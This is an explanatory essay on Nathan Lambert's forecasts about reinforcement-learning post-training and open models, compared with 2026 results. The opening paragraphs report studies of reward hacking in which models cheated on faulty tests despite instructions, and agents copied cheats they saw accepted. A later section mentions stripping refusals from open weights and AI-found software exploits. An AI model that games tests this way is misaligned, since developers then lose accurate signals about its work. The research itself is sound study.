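Asking a model not to cheat is not a reliable alternative. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), from MIRI, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reports a test in which a model cheated 80 percent of the time. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate unchanged, and asking the model to use methods the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95 percent.

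Cheating can also spread between models after training has finished. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that only a cheat could pass, and their instructions forbade cheating. Seven percent of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94 percent of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. In a variant where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34 percent of the agents who then saw one of those cheats still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

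The models' parameters never changed in these experiments, so this is not over-optimization in Lambert's sense. The agents copied cheats they saw accepted, and many cited the acceptance as their reason, so a developer who tests a model only on its own would miss the problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had the same kind of faulty test, so the figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The effect also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents cut cheating in the networks from 30 to 12 percent after three rounds.

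### Learning to search

In basic RLVR, the model writes an answer and a function checks it. By mid-2025, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was also searching the web before answering, reading the results and deciding what to search for next, sometimes going through dozens of sites to find one paper. Lambert kept returning to o3 in the interview because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company had trained it.

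Ivison had tried to use reinforcement learning to train a model to search. Lambert said that prompting a model to use a tool was easy, but getting it to learn that the tool was useful was very hard. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model tries and is rewarded for. A model's first searches tend to be clumsy. If they find nothing while answers from memory are sometimes right, answers that used search get negative advantages, and the model soon stops searching. o3 seemed to keep searching after many failures, and Lambert did not think instruction tuning could teach that.

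He guessed that OpenAI had broken the problem into many small search and retrieval tasks with checkable answers. Rewarding a whole research report would be RLHF again, since someone would have to judge which of two reports was better. Asked whether to introduce tools one at a time, he said he didn't know and that "we haven't gotten this to work". He thought a long training run would need tasks of rising difficulty, perhaps with new tools added when the model got stuck, but he knew of no automatic signal for when to add a tool.

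Companies have since made this kind of training routine. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, a talk at Cornell on 20 November 2026, Lambert (2026) showed Microsoft's figures for a day of training. The median web-research attempt took 51 minutes and 89 turns, and the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

### Skills, calibration, strategy and abstraction

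Lambert divided what reasoning models need into four parts:

- Skills: solving hard problems with long chains of working. He thought o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had already achieved this.
- Calibration: spending effort in proportion to difficulty, and knowing when to give up or ask the user.
- Strategy: choosing the right direction and the steps of a plan.
- Abstraction: breaking a large task into pieces the model can solve.

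He avoided the word "planning" because people already used it for too many things. He noted that R1 starts on a hard mathematics problem without any plan. That works for a single problem, but on a task at the edge of a model's ability, such as adding a research idea to complex software that runs on many chips, only a few plans might succeed. He said that "people don't get things for free", so if a model's plans are too vague, someone has to write training data with better ones.

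Swyx asked whether plans and memory could be tools outside the model, and Lambert did not see much difference. He conceded that including planning in the taxonomy might be "overselling it", since a good prompt might be enough. He also said he had no experience building systems that break down big tasks. The taxonomy is a researcher's guess at where the next bottlenecks would be, with no experiments behind it. Lambert still considers calibration unsolved. His November 2026 list of badly underexplored questions, in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026), includes how to control the amount of reasoning a model does.

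### Parallel attempts and verifiers

Another way to use computing power is to generate several answers at once and choose one. Swyx believed that o1 pro, a more expensive version of o1, worked roughly like this. Lambert thought that so far this made the model fail less often but didn't help it find rare answers that a single attempt would miss. Finding those would require a better verifier, the part of the system that chooses the answer.

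If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 10 percent, eight attempts give 57 percent and 64 give 99.9 percent. A system with a perfect verifier would succeed at those rates, while one that picked an attempt at random would stay at 10 percent. If a verifier accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in ten, and the system picks at random from what it accepts, the success rate cannot exceed 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 53 percent, however many attempts the system makes. If the verifier accepts only one wrong answer in a hundred, the limit is 92 percent. Lambert made the same comparison, saying that more searching eventually succeeds with an oracle, but that a preference-based reward model soon stops providing a useful signal.

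### Testing the forecasts

When Swyx asked whether Lambert's textbook on RLHF should now be about RLVR, Lambert said no. He said RLVR would change greatly in the next eighteen months and then "might just be solved", with a standard method for getting any checkable problem right. He admitted that this was an exaggeration. But he said "RLHF can never be solved", because preferences have no right answer. He therefore expected RLHF to provide steadier research problems.

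The eighteen months end in January 2027, and the first part of the forecast has come true. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, from June 2026, describes a new pattern called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers train a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, code or search, using instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning. A single student model then writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards those of the relevant specialist. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas RLVR gives one reward for a whole answer. Xiaomi introduced the method with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra were each trained with more than ten teachers. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft instead combined the specialists by instruction tuning on their outputs.

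This development counts against another of Lambert's claims from 2025. Swyx had asked whether rewards for different domains conflict, and Lambert replied that the model mostly handles it because it can distinguish between kinds of prompt. A year later, Interconnects gave reasons for the new method. One was that when mathematics, code and agent tasks are mixed in one run, improving one ability eventually weakens another. Another was that separate teams can build specialists in parallel. In the same conversation, Lambert said that a three-stage recipe like Tülu 3's "just doesn't really apply" to the newest reasoning models and agents.

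Questions about RLVR remain open. Lambert's November list includes how results scale with the amount of reinforcement learning and how to build open training environments. In the Cornell talk, he showed an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55 percent in late 2026.

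His claim about RLHF has held in one sense, since nobody has found a right answer to what people prefer. The November list also includes how to shape a model's character. But RLHF's reward models are no longer the main target of training, and the two methods are less distinct. Developers now train on both checked answers and scores from AI graders, which judge work no program can verify. Lambert says the clean distinction is useful for teaching but rare in practice.

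The book came out in summer 2026 as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Aligning and Post-training LLMs*. Its publisher, Manning, describes it as exclusively about RLHF, but it has chapters on reasoning and tool use, and Lambert added a section about on-policy distillation at the last moment. In *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)* on Interconnects, he calls it his post-training book and admits the title is "a little outdated".

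## Fully open models: the goal he set in 2025 and what followed

Most models that companies call open are only partly so. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, distinguishes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, from fully open models, which also come with their training data and code. DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight. Ai2's Olmo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Hugging Face's SmolLM are fully open, which Lambert also calls open source. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between, because Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data.

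Someone who has only the weights can run the model, fine-tune it and study how it behaves. With the data and code, a researcher can also check whether the training data contained the test questions, or change one part of the training and run it again. Tülu 3 was only partly open, because Ai2 published all of its own post-training but started from Meta's Llama 3.1, whose training data is private. Ai2 trained Olmo from scratch and published its training data too. In his farewell post on Interconnects, Lambert describes Ai2's best work as research infrastructure and recalls visiting a university where many graduate students were building on Olmo.

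Licences differ too. DeepSeek's MIT licence and the Apache licence on OpenAI's gpt-oss let anyone use, change and sell the models. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million. Lambert does not count licences like that as open source. The Open Source Initiative's definition also requires a data recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement.

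### Why open post-training was behind

In January 2024 Lambert said that open post-training trailed the leading labs in people, data and evaluation, and that claims of open models matching ChatGPT were overblown. By July 2025 Tülu 3 had overtaken Meta's models on a set of 10 to 15 tasks, while OpenAI presumably uses hundreds. Each added task requires collecting more data and balancing it with the rest.

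He also told Latent Space that academics were still relying on UltraFeedback a year after Zephyr had made it popular, and that they didn't need to be. One obstacle is that comparisons of one model's answers may be a poor fit for training another. UltraFeedback partly avoids this because it contains answers from many models.

The labs also had users, and Fanelli asked whether that let them find faults that outsiders could not. Lambert thought finding them was mostly a matter of looking at real-world data. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which has to summarize its own working notes during long jobs. A bad summary can spoil the rest of the job, but no simple program can check whether a summary is good. A lab that sees thousands of spoiled jobs can write training examples to fix the problem, but Ai2 had no comparable product to learn from.

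### The "American DeepSeek"

In January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed nearly as well as the best closed reasoning models, and Lambert called it the most unexpected win for open models. At the end of the July interview, Fanelli asked how he would build the "American DeepSeek" he had tweeted about. Lambert replied that it would not have to be American if it was fully open. Full openness is a higher standard than DeepSeek met, since it did not publish R1's training data. Latent Space's notes describe the aim as a reasoning model with transparent data, tools and infrastructure.

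His starting point was Ai2's 32-billion-parameter Olmo, which he put at about the level of the original GPT-4 "if you squint". He offered no scores for this comparison, and GPT-4 was by then more than two years old. He named several steps still to take:

- Make the model sparse. Olmo was dense, meaning that every parameter takes part in computing every token. In a sparse mixture-of-experts model, a small network sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so the model can hold far more parameters for the same computation per token.
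- Scale it up, with many more GPUs.
- Train it to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning.

He saw these as hard but incremental technical problems, and thought money and people were harder to get. DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic had each gathered strong researchers and kept many of them, whereas Ai2 was a non-profit. He said an organization could not simply announce that it would have an American DeepSeek in three years, because "no one's gonna keep paying the bills on that". Ai2 would need to tell funders a better story and do other work along the way, such as trying new architectures or showing what open models could do with private data.

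The following month Lambert made the argument publicly through the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign he worked on at weekends.

### Where open models might win

In the interview, Lambert described, with varying confidence, several areas where open models might have an advantage. He did not expect them to win by copying ChatGPT.

Private data was the most straightforward. A hospital or law firm may have records it will never send to another company's servers, and an open model can run where the records are. But the model would have to explore a collection it had never seen, trying a few searches to learn what was there before making a plan. Lambert thought models in 2025 mostly used tools as steps in a plan they already had, and that developers would need to train them to explore first. He also noticed that newer reasoning models were scoring lower on SimpleQA, a test of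 obscure facts, when they could not search. If models were going to look things up anyway, how much they had memorized mattered less. Swyx objected that a model needs some knowledge to choose its search terms, and Lambert agreed.

Small specialized models were another possibility. Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, works better the narrower the task is. Lambert imagined a 100-million-parameter model that only converted tables from Markdown to LaTeX. It would be almost free to run and would answer instantly. Swyx replied that in five years one large model would do all such jobs. Running models on users' own devices would be a reason to keep them small, but Lambert thought fewer people did this than was assumed, since most users of open models use them through a hosted service.

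Lambert called his third idea, routing, a moonshot and did not know whether it would work. A router sends each request to the model that suits it best. OpenAI can route only among its own models, but an open system could draw on thousands from Hugging Face. Fanelli saw the use of this for images, having found 55 background removers on one site, but for text he would just use the best model.

Personality interested Lambert mainly as a research topic. A company that serves one model to everybody has to choose one character, whereas with open weights "everybody can have exactly the model they want", provided fine-tuning changes a model's character better than prompting does. He was advising a student who was comparing ways to change a model's character, which Lambert called character training. He wanted Olmo to be a base that others could adapt as they liked, with a slightly conservative default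 personality that did not pretend to be human. His November 2026 list of underexplored questions still includes character training, now with its effects on safety and trust.

Lambert later emphasized smaller models more. When he left Ai2, he said he was most excited about medium-sized open models trained for specific tasks, which could complement the largest models and cost much less. By November 2026, several companies were selling this kind of training and hosting. But Lambert, who had earlier expressed doubt about funding for Ai2's project, said it was still unclear who across the field would pay to build the next generation of open models.

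### Specifications and constitutions

If developers choose a model's character, they can write that choice down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. Lambert was an early admirer and argued that a specification was much more useful than a constitution. He regarded a constitution as an intermediate training artifact that a developer feeds to the training algorithm to get the model it wants. Anthropic's 2022 method fits that description, since it used written principles to revise answers and choose between them. Such principles can produce good training data without accurately describing how the model should behave.

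A specification describes a model's intended behaviour directly. Developers building on the model can see where it is heading, and regulators can tell intended behaviour from training errors. For example, if a model refuses to discuss a sensitive subject that it should discuss under the specification, the refusal is a fault. Lambert liked that OpenAI's first version included behaviour its models could not yet manage safely, because it showed what the company wanted. Swyx suggested that Anthropic's nearest equivalent was Claude's system prompt, its standing instructions. Lambert called that incomplete, because a system prompt covers only the present model. He hoped Anthropic would write a specification but was not optimistic.

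Anthropic published such a document in January 2026 and called it a constitution. It sets out how Claude should act and why, so it does what Lambert wanted from a specification. Anthropic also uses it for training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well, and both helped reduce misbehaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits.

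So the same document can state the goal and help train the model towards it, which Lambert's distinction did not allow for. The results also suggest that explaining the reasons for a behaviour may be more useful than listing examples of it. His argument about transparency still holds, because it depends on the document being public and describing intended behaviour, whatever it is called.

### From gpt-oss to Trillium Labs

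Lambert expected OpenAI's forthcoming open model to be best in class for some size and some set of tasks, because "OpenAI only does things like that". OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, five days after the episode came out, as two sparse models of about 120 and 20 billion parameters. It reported that the larger one came close to its o4-mini on reasoning tests and ran on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. Those results broadly fit Lambert's forecast. Swyx had hoped OpenAI would share its techniques as well as the weights, but it kept the training data and code private.

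Ai2 followed with Olmo 3 in November 2025, releasing dense models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to reason. Ai2 reported that the larger reasoning model came close to the performance of Alibaba's Qwen 3 of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. Lambert had listed both reasoning and a sparse model as steps in July, but Olmo 3 did not include a sparse model.

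It was also later than the June or July release Ai2 had wanted. Lambert wrote on leaving that "we were too slow to react to reasoning models", even though Tülu 3 had already used similar methods. In the July interview, while the work was still going on, he had explained part of the delay. Once a project has more than five or ten people, they form habits around its existing recipe and tests. A reasoning model needed a new recipe, and the team had to decide whether to branch from the old one or start from scratch. The delay did give them the chance to train a bigger model.

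Lambert left Ai2 in June 2026 without getting another large post-training project started. He wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been and that the gap was growing. He then founded Trillium Labs, a non-profit for post-training research, and became its executive director. In the Cornell talk that November, Lambert said that complete post-training at the frontier was becoming unaffordable for outsiders, as the earlier stage of training had by the start of 2023. He said a lot of funding and commitment could solve this, although a year earlier he had doubted that a non-profit could raise the money for such a goal.

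Another non-profit project, Marin, has since built a fully open sparse model called Snowball, described in *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026). It has 67 billion parameters and uses about 2 billion of them for each token. Before post-training, it beat Marin's earlier dense 32-billion-parameter model on that model's own set of tests, with a tenth of the computation. After post-training, it reached about the level of gpt-oss, fourteen months after OpenAI released that model. Feuer estimates that Snowball is 9 to 15 months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, and attributes the gap to immature software and a shortage of public data for reinforcement learning. Other small laboratories buy that data from brokers, which a project cannot do if it wants to publish everything.

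### The gap in December 2026

Open-weight models are much closer to the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. At release, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 was 71.

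Lambert measures the gap in the same way. In *Podcast #21*, on 2 December, Lambert (2026) called Ergo the best American open-weight model in a while. He put Ergo at about 38 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s on a separate index that the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to compare new releases. He was surprised that Ergo came from Amazon, which had closed its artificial general intelligence laboratory in July. Ergo has about a trillion parameters and a sparse design, two of the steps he named in 2025. But Amazon released only the weights, under a licence that gives it a share of some users' revenue, and Lambert wanted to know whether such licences earned enough to keep companies releasing models.

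A single number of days hides how uneven these models are. Amazon (2026) published the following scores with Ergo:

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public programming test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 71.2 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 35.7 | 21.3 | 67.9 | 61.2 |
| Amazon's own unpublished tasks | 58.6 | 65.4 | 80.8 | 85.3 |

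The open models lead on the public programming test but trail by 15 to 27 points on tasks that Amazon kept private. Developers can train towards a well-known test, deliberately or not, so the private tasks are probably the better guide, although Amazon chose them and they may favour Ergo over Kimi. On those tasks Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which is consistent with a gap of about six months. The three-month gap for Kimi may be an underestimate. In October, Lambert (2026) said in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* that users' impressions of the model were mixed and that it might be "a tiny bit RL fried", meaning that too much reinforcement learning had made it worse in ordinary use.

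### The case against releasing weights

In July 2025 Lambert told Latent Space that it would be "better for the world if more things are open", but he did not discuss misuse. The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. A company that serves a closed model can watch for abuse, close accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Once people have copied the weights, none of this works. People can also remove a model's trained refusals (abliteration), and Lambert's October podcast linked to two companies that sell access to models altered in this way. The worry is greatest for cyberattacks, because attackers can use the same models that defenders use to find flaws in software.

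Lambert accepts some of this risk because he believes that open models reduce the danger of a few companies controlling a powerful technology, and that safety research suffers when only those companies can do it. Lambert and Xu (2026) went further in June in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, calling open source "safe, secure" and pointing to its place in most of the world's software. The comparison with software is weak on security. Openness helps secure ordinary programs because people can read the code, find a flaw and send everyone a corrected version. Nobody can read a model's weights that way, and an attacker has no reason to install the correction.

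Anthropic made the objection concrete in April 2026 when it announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, and warned that the fallout "could be severe" if such abilities spread. The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into criminal hands. In early autumn, Lambert answered that if the weights had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". His evidence was GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model released in August that he judged as good as Mythos at hacking. More than a month after its release, he saw little public sign that much had changed. He thought a leak would have sped up an existing trend in cyberattacks rather than caused a sudden jump.

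The inference has a gap because GLM-5.3 came out four months after the Mythos announcement, and software companies had used some of that time to find and fix flaws. Attackers with Mythos in April would have faced software without those fixes. A month is also a short time to look for harm, since victims can take longer than that to discover a break-in.

Within weeks, a run of critical flaws that people called Black October emerged in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab. On 25 October, Lambert and his co-host Florian Brand asked on their podcast whether they had been wrong about open weights. Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that he was not a cyber expert. He conceded that he should have explained that by "fine" he meant an expensive and difficult period of repair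 that the industry would get through. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had predicted instability but not catastrophe.

The October flaws are weak evidence against open models in particular, because security researchers found the PHP ones with OpenAI's and Google's closed models, as The Next Web reported that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. A test by the research group Epoch AI is more relevant to open weights. Its staff used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert replied that an attacker would still have to get people to visit the site, and that finding a flaw is only one of several steps in causing harm. That is true, but luring people to a website is one of the easier steps.

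The gap between open and closed models also affects how long defenders have to make repairs. If an open model can find a class of flaws three months after a closed one can, defenders have about three months to fix them before anyone can attack with a model that no company controls. Fully open models like Olmo and Snowball are too far behind to shorten that time, so the objection applies mainly to the strongest open-weight models. It would also apply to a fully open model if Lambert's project caught up.
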